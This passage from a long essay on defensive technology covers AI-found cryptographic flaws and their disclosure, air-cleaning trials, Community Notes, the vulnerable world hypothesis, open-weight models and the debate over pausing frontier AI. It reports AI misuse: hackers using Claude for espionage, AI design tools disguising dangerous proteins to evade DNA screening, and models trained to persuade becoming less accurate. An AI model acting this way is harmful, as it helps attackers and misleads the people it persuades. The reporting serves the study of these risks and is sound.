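AI found weaknesses of this second kind in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an exponential algorithm might need 2<sup>1,024</sup> steps, while one that needs n<sup>log<sub>2</sub> n</sup> steps would finish in 2<sup>100</sup>. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the new US standards but expected the attack to improve.

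Two days later, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

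The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

The joint federal statement found no "immediate and widespread threat", but a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both may be right, because a weakness that is hard to use today can still be serious for secrets that must last for decades. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026)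 reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The official remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. The NSA told operators of national security systems to switch immediately. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did so partly because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Eight companies backed the call: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

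The main new standards rely on lattices, the same mathematics that Claude had just attacked in November. The panel still advised people to switch, and there seems to be no better option, but this may not be the last switch. The NSA also asked operators for "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that engineers can exchange one algorithm for another without replacing everything around it (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

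Switching to new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that secrets are at risk if the time they must last plus the time needed to switch exceeds the time until attackers can break the encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, switching takes three years, and a hostile government will be able to read the old encryption in five. The total of thirteen years exceeds five, and records the hospital sends today will become readable halfway through their ten years. Switching in six months instead of three years would protect another two and a half years of records, but not those the government already has.

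### Whether to name the algorithms

Buterin complained that the researchers should publish their findings, or at least name the affected algorithms. He has a stake in the matter because Ethereum's signatures, like Bitcoin's, rely on elliptic curves, and the companies have not said whether those are affected. A blockchain also has no operator who can move everyone to a new algorithm quickly.

Publishing everything now would be dangerous because most of the internet has not switched, and an attacker could use the method the same day. The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses. It also implies that the method may not stay secret for long, though it only needs to stay secret until people have switched.

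Whether to name the algorithms is harder to decide. Naming them would help hostile researchers choose where to point their own models. But the companies have already revealed that weaknesses exist, that AI can find them, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. Only a handful of widely used methods fit that description, so an attacker with enough computing power could investigate them all. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times has reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance, which shortens the list further.

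Naming the weak algorithm would matter little to a company that can replace all its old cryptography at once, since it would do the same thing whichever algorithm was weak. It would help a small hospital or software project decide what to replace first, and it would let outside cryptographers check whether the official advice is enough. At present people have to trust two AI companies and governments, and the NSA and GCHQ break codes as well as protect them. An agency that knows of a weakness its rivals haven't found has a reason to want others to fix it slowly. There is no evidence that either agency has acted on that motive here, and both have told people to hurry.

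Buterin's weaker demand seems reasonable, though perhaps the companies should not have to meet it immediately. They could promise to name the algorithms on a fixed date, similar to the 90-day convention for disclosing ordinary flaws, and disclose the methods later. They have offered no date for either. Someone who knows the methods might have a good reason for this, but outsiders cannot see it, which makes the arrangement hard to trust.

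### What the head start has bought

Mozilla's 271 fixes and the earlier switch at Anthropic and OpenAI are real gains, and attackers had not obviously used any of the same weaknesses first. It is harder to tell how many attacks the head start prevented, because no one can observe what would have happened without Project Glasswing. The calm that lasted until September could mean that defenders used their time well, or that criminals needed a few months to adopt new tools.

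The gains also went mostly to organizations that could act on them. Two months of early access is useful to a large company with its own engineers, but not to a volunteer with 40 unread bug reports or a clinic running equipment that its maker no longer supports. Anthropic drew a similar lesson when it extended the program to about 150 more organizations, and wrote of shifting its help "from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing, fixing, and deploying patched software". Paying maintainers, replacing old equipment and verifying the few programs that everything else depends on would probably now speed up defense more than funding better ways to find flaws, and none of this work requires access to the strongest model.

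## Whether defenses work against pandemics and false information

A company that patches its own servers is safer even if other companies don't patch theirs. Protection against diseases and rumors depends much more on other people, because both spread from person to person. These are also the fields where Buterin most hopes technology can replace health mandates and censorship. That is hard to do, because a defense can be well worth having but too weak to make a rule unnecessary.

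### How partial measures combine

Suppose each patient infects an average of 2.5 other people, which is called the reproduction number. If cleaner air prevents 40% of infections, the reproduction number falls to 1.5. If masks prevent 40% of the rest, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out because the number is below one. With either measure alone, it would be 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing.

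Filters and ventilation remove virus particles from a room. Germicidal ultraviolet light leaves the particles in the air but damages the virus so it can't infect anyone. Engineers measure the effect of all three in air changes per hour, so a lamp that halves the amount of live virus counts as much as doubling the ventilation. Vaccines reduce the number of people the virus can infect. People can test wastewater for pathogens to learn when to start using the other measures, but testing doesn't prevent infections by itself.

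The measures' effects multiply only if each one blocks infections that the others miss. If half of all infections come from virus that drifts across a room and half from close contact, even perfect air cleaning only lowers the reproduction number from 2.5 to 1.25. Adding lamps to a room with excellent filters would then achieve almost nothing, but masks or vaccines could still help.

A measure can slow an outbreak even if each case still infects more than one other person on average. If it prevents 18% of infections at every step of transmission, the tenth step produces about one-seventh as many new cases as it would have otherwise.

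### Ultraviolet light in the laboratory and in care homes

Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers keep the light near the ceiling or inside a closed unit. Far-UVC lamps emit a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometers, which barely penetrates living cells, so they can shine on a whole room with people in it.

Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested far-UVC lamps in a room at Columbia University where workers empty used mouse bedding. Emptying the bedding releases an airborne norovirus that infects mice but not people. With four ceiling lamps on, the air contained 99.8% less infectious virus than with them off. The researchers couldn't fully explain so large a drop, because their benchtop experiments implied that it would take much stronger lamps. Allowing for poor air mixing,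 they estimated that the effect was equivalent to roughly 1,500 extra air changes an hour, though it could have been as low as 200, which is still far more than ordinary ventilation provides.

That experiment measured virus in the air, not infections in people. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes and counted infections. They divided each home into two zones. For six weeks, units ran in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of one zone and stayed off in the other. After a two-week break, the zones swapped. Over seven cycles, residents had 248 respiratory infections with the units off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was 9% lower with the light, but the 95% range ran from 23% lower to 9% higher, so chance could easily account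 for the difference.

A second analysis, which followed the running total of infections over all 110 weeks, found a statistically significant drop of 12.2% per week. The planned comparison deserves more weight, because the researchers added the second analysis afterward and it uses the same infections. But residents and staff moved freely between zones, and the bedrooms had no units, so the trial may have understated what the light can do. The results make a large benefit from this arrangement unlikely, but not a modest one. People in the homes also knew when the units were on. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial that uses sham devices to avoid that problem.

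The evidence for far-UVC from care homes is much weaker. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two Danish homes fitted with lamps to ten others. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms had 31% fewer, which could have been chance, although more light should have helped at least as much. Each arrangement was tested in only one home and the homes were not randomly assigned, so any other difference between them would look like an effect of the lamps. At least one author is also affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer.

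Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes far-UVC, published a research plan in March 2025 that put large randomized trials last, after work on doses and safety, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025). One safety concern is that the light starts chemical reactions that can form ozone and fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues studied this in a conference room in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (2025). Buonanno and colleagues saw no rise in ozone, but the air in their room was replaced about 36 times an hour, a rate few offices come close to.

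### Filters in care homes and schools

Air filters have had larger trials. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomized 95 English care homes to receive portable filters or carry on as usual, and 91 completed the trial. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms had 8% fewer respiratory infections, but the uncertainty range ran from 36% fewer to 33% more, so the filters may have had a useful benefit or none. Staff kept the filters on about 97% of the time, so switched-off filters can't explain the result.

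The filters may have been too weak, since the homes ran them on quiet settings. A unit in a common room cleaned 160 cubic meters of air an hour, or about three liters a second per person in a lounge with 15 people. Vartiainen, Ehder-Gahm and colleagues added about 20 liters a second per person in four Helsinki day care centers, and children had 18% fewer infections (range 2 to 31%), according to *Air cleaning reduces incident infections in day care* (2024). But the analysis included only 51 of the 262 children invited, and the parents who reported illnesses could have known when the cleaners were on. The City of Vaasa's *Additional air purifiers were tested in daycare* (2025) describes another Finnish test, which found no significant change in sick leave but covered only one center for one autumn.

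School trials have had mixed results. In *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025) analyzed air from 200 American classrooms, each with four real or four sham purifiers. The real ones nearly doubled the rate at which a typical classroom received clean air, which should have cut airborne virus almost in half. The odds of high exposure were half as large with real purifiers, but the uncertainty range ran from 92% lower to more than three times higher, so the trial could hardly confirm or refute the prediction. However, classrooms with real purifiers had about one fewer kind of virus in the air.

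*The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (Bonan, Granella and colleagues, 2025) found that purifiers in Milan reduced absences by 12.5%, at a cost of about €11 per day of absence prevented. But Milan's air is dirty, so the purifiers may have helped children with asthma as well as stopping infections. *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026) found fewer absences for illness in Nebraska in fall and spring, but little change in winter and no improvement in overall attendance. The winter result does not fit the expectation that filters stop winter viruses.

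The trials make a reduction of 10 to 20% plausible but do not establish it. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a summary of research by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal light can suppress airborne spread by 30 to 75%, but no randomized trial of people in these settings has yet shown this. If each measure reduced spread by 18%, it would take five independent measures to bring a reproduction number of 2.5 below one.

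The best reason to expect a larger effect is that these trials cleaned only some of the air people breathed. A child in a clean day care center can still catch a cold from a brother or on a bus. If half of the Helsinki children's infections came from day care, an 18% drop overall means a 36% drop in infections caught there. Cleaning the air in every shared building might bring the overall drop much closer to 36%. It would also leave fewer sick people to start new chains of infection, an effect that a trial in a few buildings can't measure.

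### Early warning and fast vaccines

If cases double every three days, an outbreak found nine days sooner has one-eighth as many cases. How much earlier wastewater testing finds an outbreak depends on what it is compared with. In New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge daily. The signal ran about a week ahead of published test results but at most two days ahead of the dates when patients gave their samples, so most of the lead came from reporting delays.

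Testing wastewater is more useful when infected people don't feel ill. After polio paralyzed a man in Rockland County, New York, in 2022, officials found the virus in the sewage of several counties, although no one else there had reported paralysis. The officials knew to look for polio, but detecting a new pathogen requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs far more because the pathogen is a tiny part of it.

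Testing and manufacturing a vaccine now take longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the genome's release in January 2020. American regulators authorized the first Covid vaccine, a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Companies and regulators spent most of the months in between on testing and manufacturing. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccines within 100 days, a target that several governments have adopted, would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths.

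In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines that by 2042 any modern medical facility could make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks of an outbreak. The instructions are realistic, but a few weeks is too short to learn whether a vaccine causes harm after three months. Researchers could save time by testing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses before an outbreak, so that only the last adjustment is new. This testing costs money even in years without an outbreak. In August 2025, the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

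Even a vaccine that is ready in a month has to be combined with other defenses. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in 30 days. If cleaner air and masks lengthen the doubling time to six days, the outbreak grows 32-fold over the same period.

### AI on both sides of biology

The first evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon came from written tests. In 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners gave virologists hard questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialties. The virologists answered about 22% correctly, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

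In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, not just answer questions about it. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting a series of biology tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The study is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or about people who already have training.

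AI has also exposed weaknesses in existing defenses. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI design tools could disguise dangerous proteins to get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They had warned the suppliers before publishing, and a software update fixed most of the problem. As in computer security, giving defenders a head start worked because a few companies could install the fix.

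Biology is generally harder to patch. AI can help design a vaccine as readily as it can help alter a virus, but defenders must then test the vaccine, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Attackers also have to do difficult work by hand, but they can work in secret and need to succeed only once. The defenders' disadvantage is a strong argument for filters, lamps and masks, which work in much the same way against new and known pathogens, although their results so far have been modest.

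### Who gains from clean air and who pays

A well-fitted respirator or a good vaccine protects the person who uses it even if no one else has one, and it also protects other people. An air filter protects everyone in the room. *Do Air Filters Improve Student Learning?* (Kremer, Romero and Saavedra, 2025) reports that about a quarter of American households own an air purifier, but a purifier at home doesn't clean the air at work or school. Wastewater monitoring is almost useless to one person acting alone.

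When a restaurant owner cleans the air, as when a factory owner filters smoke, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Kremer and colleagues studied public purchase by putting portable filters in randomly chosen public high schools in Bogotá. Fine particles in classrooms fell by only about 4% in the first year, perhaps partly because many classrooms have open vents. Test scores rose very slightly that year and not at all the next. The researchers didn't measure infections.

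They still concluded that the filters were probably worth buying, mostly because the filters are so cheap. They estimated that pandemic school closures cost each student about $31 a year in future earnings, averaged over years with and without pandemics. If filters made such closures 7% less likely, the savings would cover their cost, which implies that they cost around $2 per student per year.

Hay and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about English care homes. Equipping one home with 15 filters would cost about £10,000 over five years, and equipping all of them up to £154 million, so they advised homes to stay with handwashing, ventilation, vaccination and other existing measures. They asked whether filters help in ordinary winters, while Kremer and colleagues also treated filters as insurance against a rare disaster, which can be worth buying even if it pays out nothing in most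 years. But the 7% is an assumption, and no one has shown that filters would keep any school open.

Buterin's model for cleaning indoor air is the engineering movement that ended cholera in many cities by cleaning the water. It is a good model, though it also shows that this kind of defense still needs some compulsion. Residents of those cities do not have to boil their tap water, but the law requires them to pay for it and utilities to keep it safe. Clean air could similarly spare people from lockdowns if governments required more of building owners.

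### Corrections that opponents agree on

Community Notes, Buterin's leading example of a defense against false information, lets volunteers on X write short corrections to posts and rate one another's work. In a simple vote, the larger political camp could decide which corrections appear. X instead fits a formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

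Here μ is the average rating and i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater tends to be. The two f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement among users. The software infers these positions from which users give similar ratings. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is how helpful people find the note after allowing for whose side it favors. In the basic version, X shows a note if i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40.

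Suppose μ and i<sub>u</sub> add up to 0.2. One note gets 900 ratings from the left, 90% of them favorable, and 100 from the right, 10% of them favorable. Another gets 70% favorable ratings from each side. The first note would win a simple vote by 82% to 70%. But the midpoint between the two sides' ratings of it is only 0.5, and subtracting 0.2 leaves an i<sub>n</sub> of 0.3, so X doesn't show it. The second note has an i<sub>n</sub> of 0.5, so X shows it.

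This makes it hard for one camp to get a slanted note shown, but it also lets either camp block an accurate one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. It found that for 74% of the posts, X wasn't showing the notes to all users. The group chose the posts, so the figure may not hold for X as a whole, but people would especially want the system to work during elections.

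When notes do appear, people share the posts much less. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by 44%. Over the whole life of the post, reposts fell by only about 12%. The two repost figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note arrived. If notes arrived when only half of it had happened, they would prevent about 23% of all reposts.

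Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied Community Notes as a whole and found no clear drop in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced it. They thought notes came too late to affect the early hours, when posts spread fastest. The two studies are compatible, because if one misleading post in ten gets a note and each note prevents 12% of that post's reposts, total reposts of misleading posts fall by about 1%, which would be very hard to detect.

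Since July 2025, X has let AI programs draft Community Notes, which people then rate. This can speed up the writing, but each note must still wait for enough raters from both sides. X could show notes immediately by using an AI to predict how both sides would rate them, but users would then have to trust whoever runs the AI. The system was designed to ask both sides so that users wouldn't need that kind of trust.

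### AI that persuades and AI that corrects

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Each then had a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that people who believe conspiracy theories hardly respond to evidence, so the result is encouraging for defenses against false information.

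Other experiments show that attackers can use the same ability. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. This supports Wei Dai's worry that AI will improve at manipulating people faster than at protecting them.

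In the most direct comparison, from 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. A later conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed the increase in belief.

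A developer can therefore give the defender an advantage by requiring the model to be accurate, though anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the requirement. The experiments also don't show how people would come to have these conversations outside a study, because the researchers paid participants to talk to an AI that disagreed with them. A propagandist can run thousands of accounts that approach people unasked, while someone who believes a conspiracy theory has to want a second opinion before consulting an AI that disputes it.

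The AI adviser that Buterin wants on everyone's device would help its user even if nobody else had one. It would cost little, and the user would have a reason to pay for it. Community Notes can't help anyone until it has many raters. Buterin proposes extending something like it to the whole internet through browsers, which would be much harder than building the software because few pages would attract enough raters from both sides.

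Volunteers write community notes for free, but they rely on the work of paid fact-checkers. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that notes cite professional fact-checkers far more often than earlier research had suggested, especially when a post is part of a wider false story. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and adopt community notes instead. If other companies do the same, volunteers will have fewer investigations to cite.

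## Whether protection is possible without central control

Air filters and software patches protect people without giving anyone authority over them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom made the strongest case that such protection may not be enough. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. People keep getting better at drawing them but cannot put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray (mixed). He worried about a black ball, an invention that would by default destroy any civilization that made it.

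Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Billions of people would be able to do it, and even if hardly anyone wanted to, those few would be enough to make cities unlivable.

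The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- Governments can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States can't reliably solve their most serious joint problems, such as arms races.
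- People's motives vary as widely as they do now, so at least a few would destroy civilization if they could.

Bostrom thinks that a world able to survive every kind of black ball would need both better policing, to stop a lone bomber, and better cooperation between governments, to stop them from arming against each other. He has little hope of changing people's motives, because even a few remaining destructive people would be too many. To show what sufficient policing might involve, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for signs of bomb-making and alerts an officer. The name is sarcastic, and he doesn't recommend introducing the tags now.

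He claims only that nobody has good grounds to be confident that the hypothesis is false, which is hard to dispute.

### How much policing defenses could replace

Bostrom's argument is strongest when there is no defense against a weapon. Partial defenses exist against most weapons, and they change how much policing people need.

Suppose a million people could each launch a catastrophic attack, and one of them tries in an average year. To keep the risk near 0.1% a year, the police would have to stop 99.9% of attempts, which would probably take something like the tags. If vaccines, sensors and secure software made 90% of attempts fail, the police would have to stop only 99% of them. If defenses made 99% fail, the police would have to stop 90%, which sounds more like good detective work. Even then, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century, so people would want to keep improving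 both the defenses and the policing.

Buterin's program can make much surveillance unnecessary, but not policing. If people could make nuclear bombs at home from glass and metal, surveillance would still be needed, because no affordable defense protects a city from a nuclear explosion inside it.

D/acc's other answer is that central control is also dangerous. A government that can detect 99.9% of secret bomb-makers can also detect nearly everyone planning to remove it from power. If it had a 1% chance each year of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance over a century would be 63%, and the tyrant would inherit the surveillance tags. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and treats the need for protection as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, so people disagree partly because they find different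 disasters easier to imagine.

In Buterin's 2023 polls, his followers preferred a ten-year delay to control by a monopoly in all nine cases, and by at least two to one in six of them. But the groups of followers who answered overlapped, so the results are much weaker evidence than nine independent surveys. The polls also had no option for releasing the technology to everyone, and they presented the delay as if it would happen without enforcement. A worldwide ten-year delay would need someone to enforce it, and some of the people who voted for it might have changed their minds if they had known who that was.

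### Many superintelligences instead of one

If central control is dangerous, the obvious alternative is many AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin discussed this in 2023 under the name "polytheistic AI" and doubted that the arrangement would last, mostly because of what he had seen at Ethereum.

The computers that vote on Ethereum's transactions can run any of several programs, each written by a different team. A decision becomes final once it has two-thirds of the votes. If more than two-thirds of the votes come from computers running the same program, a single bug could make the whole network finalize a mistake. A program called Prysm once had a share of more than 70%. By November 2023 its share was under 45%. Buterin stressed that the drop came from people noticing the danger and deliberately coordinating to press operators to switch, not from the market alone.

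The effort helped in December 2025, when a bug in Prysm disrupted the computers running it just after an upgrade. Participation fell to about 75%, which was still above two-thirds, so Ethereum kept finalizing transactions. If Prysm had still had its old share, finalization would have stopped. Similar pressure had worked less well on Geth, a program that handles a different part of running the network. In early 2024, roughly four-fifths of the network still ran Geth.

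Ethereum is a favorable case for rebalancing, because its users care unusually strongly about decentralization and an operator can switch programs in a few hours. But a company that depends on the best available AI would lose money by switching to the third best. Buterin worries more that no outside force could restore the balance once AIs are more capable than humans and the leading AI can use its lead to improve itself. The people who rebalanced Ethereum were stronger than the programs they were rebalancing. Even if several AIs stayed in balance, humans might still end up as their pets.

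He returned to the subject in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. He argued that two limits used to stop the largest companies and governments from absorbing everything else: they became clumsy as they grew, and their knowledge leaked to rivals. In his view, automation is weakening the first limit, since a company can now expand without managing many more people, and proprietary software is weakening the second, because customers can use a product without being able to inspect or alter it. To spread knowledge faster, he suggested measures such as a tax that falls as a company shares more of its technology, and software that connects to a dominant service without its owner's permission.

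Power can also be divided inside a large organization. Lido, a service that pools people's ether and votes on their behalf, held about a quarter of the votes on Ethereum. Buterin observed that this alarmed people less than a single company with that share would have, because many separate operators run Lido's computers and depositors have ways to block its decisions.

All these measures distribute power more evenly, but they also give more people access to powerful tools. Buterin recognizes this and offers d/acc as the way to make a world with many centers of power safe enough to live in. The argument for spreading power therefore depends on the defenses working.

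### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the most severe test of that dependence. A clinic can run one on its own machine without sending patients' records abroad, and no supplier can cut off its access. A criminal gets the same benefits, and nobody can recall the model after its release. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

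Criminals and spies misuse closed models as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and notified the victims. If the hackers had downloaded a model instead, nobody would have been monitoring them or able to ban their accounts. Some of the attackers of autumn 2026 escaped such oversight because they ran their hacking agents on cheap open models.

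Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Both sides can use that figure. So short a gap makes it hard for any closed laboratory to dominate the rest of the world, but it also leaves defenders who get a dangerous capability first, as in Project Glasswing, only months before everyone else has it.

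The cryptographic weaknesses announced in early December 2026 show why those months matter. If the same gap applied, an open model could find them between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and much of the internet will take longer. The gap is probably wider, because unreleased models found the weaknesses, though the companies haven't said when they found them. Mowshowitz wrote that week that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

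Developers can do some of the safety work before they publish a model. Before OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered, and only slightly better in biology than existing open models. The test was sensible because it measured what an attacker could do with the model after removing its restrictions, but it could not account for better retraining methods that someone might invent later.

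Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried a different approach the same month. They removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The filtering did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted later attempts to train them on the missing material, even when given 300 million tokens (pieces of words). But a model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method would hinder a novice more than a biologist who already has the right papers. Nobody knows whether it works as well on much larger models.

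These results support judging each model separately, which is roughly Anthropic's stated position. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, quotes the company as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic was responding to an open letter, backed by most of the largest technology companies, that opposed a ban. Iaso, a programmer, thinks the company's position effectively amounts to one.

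That is an exaggeration for ordinary models but may be accurate for the strongest ones. A closed model can pass a safety test with its filters and monitoring in place, but a fair test of an open model would have to remove these safeguards because users can. Above some level of ability, the same rule could therefore block every open model while allowing every closed one, leaving only a few companies with the best AI.

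A ban would also be hard to enforce. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could implement one and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. Governments could probably stop large cloud companies from hosting a banned model, which would make it more expensive to use at scale. But they could do little about copies people already had, and most of the capable open models come from China.

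In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold asks Dario Amodei to support the opposite law, which would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the race. It might, since a company has less reason to spend billions on a model that its competitors can sell the next day. But the rule would exempt internal models, so a laboratory could keep its best AI private and use it to do research or run other businesses. The laboratory would then have more private power than before, while the public would get the second-best models, and nobody could withdraw a dangerous one after its weights were published.

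Open weights also spread power less than they seem to. Anyone can run a published model, but only a few companies can afford to train the next one. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, people who rely on their models would keep the ones they had but fall further behind every month.

### Whether careful people should build it first

In the autumn of 2026, people who fear superintelligence argued about whether a good center is better than none. The argument began with *Against SURA*, a post by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*. He criticized the view that people should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" (SURA). He defined SURA as the view that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop developing frontier AI even if it expects its rivals to continue (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply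 Confused*). Its worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if China doesn't.

Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, and he calls all the plans that aim at one "Plan A". "Plan C" is the fallback if those plans fail. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and work only on making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

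By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander argues that Plan A probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in Plan C. He thinks people should support a pause while preparing for the possibility that they won't get one. In his view, SURA would ruin Plan C by taking careful people out of the companies where they would be needed, and would also make a pause less likely.

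Whether this argument holds depends partly on how likely Plan C is to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance, and people have a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance under Plan C. Their overall chance of survival is 54%. If resignations raise the chance of a pause to 15% but reduce Plan C's chance of success by a tenth, to 45%, the overall chance falls to about 52%, and Alexander is right. But if Plan C had only a 10% chance of success to begin with, the same resignations would raise the overall chance from 18% to about 21%. That is why people who are very pessimistic about making superintelligence safe tend to favor quitting.

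Mowshowitz grants that a pause may well fail, and he calls that Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts people have to choose. He thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help Plan C too, and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) complains in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving describes a company that stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody else stops. The company loses a limited amount of time at most. Irving concedes that this isn't simple, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really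 stopped too.

### Buterin's objection to Plan C

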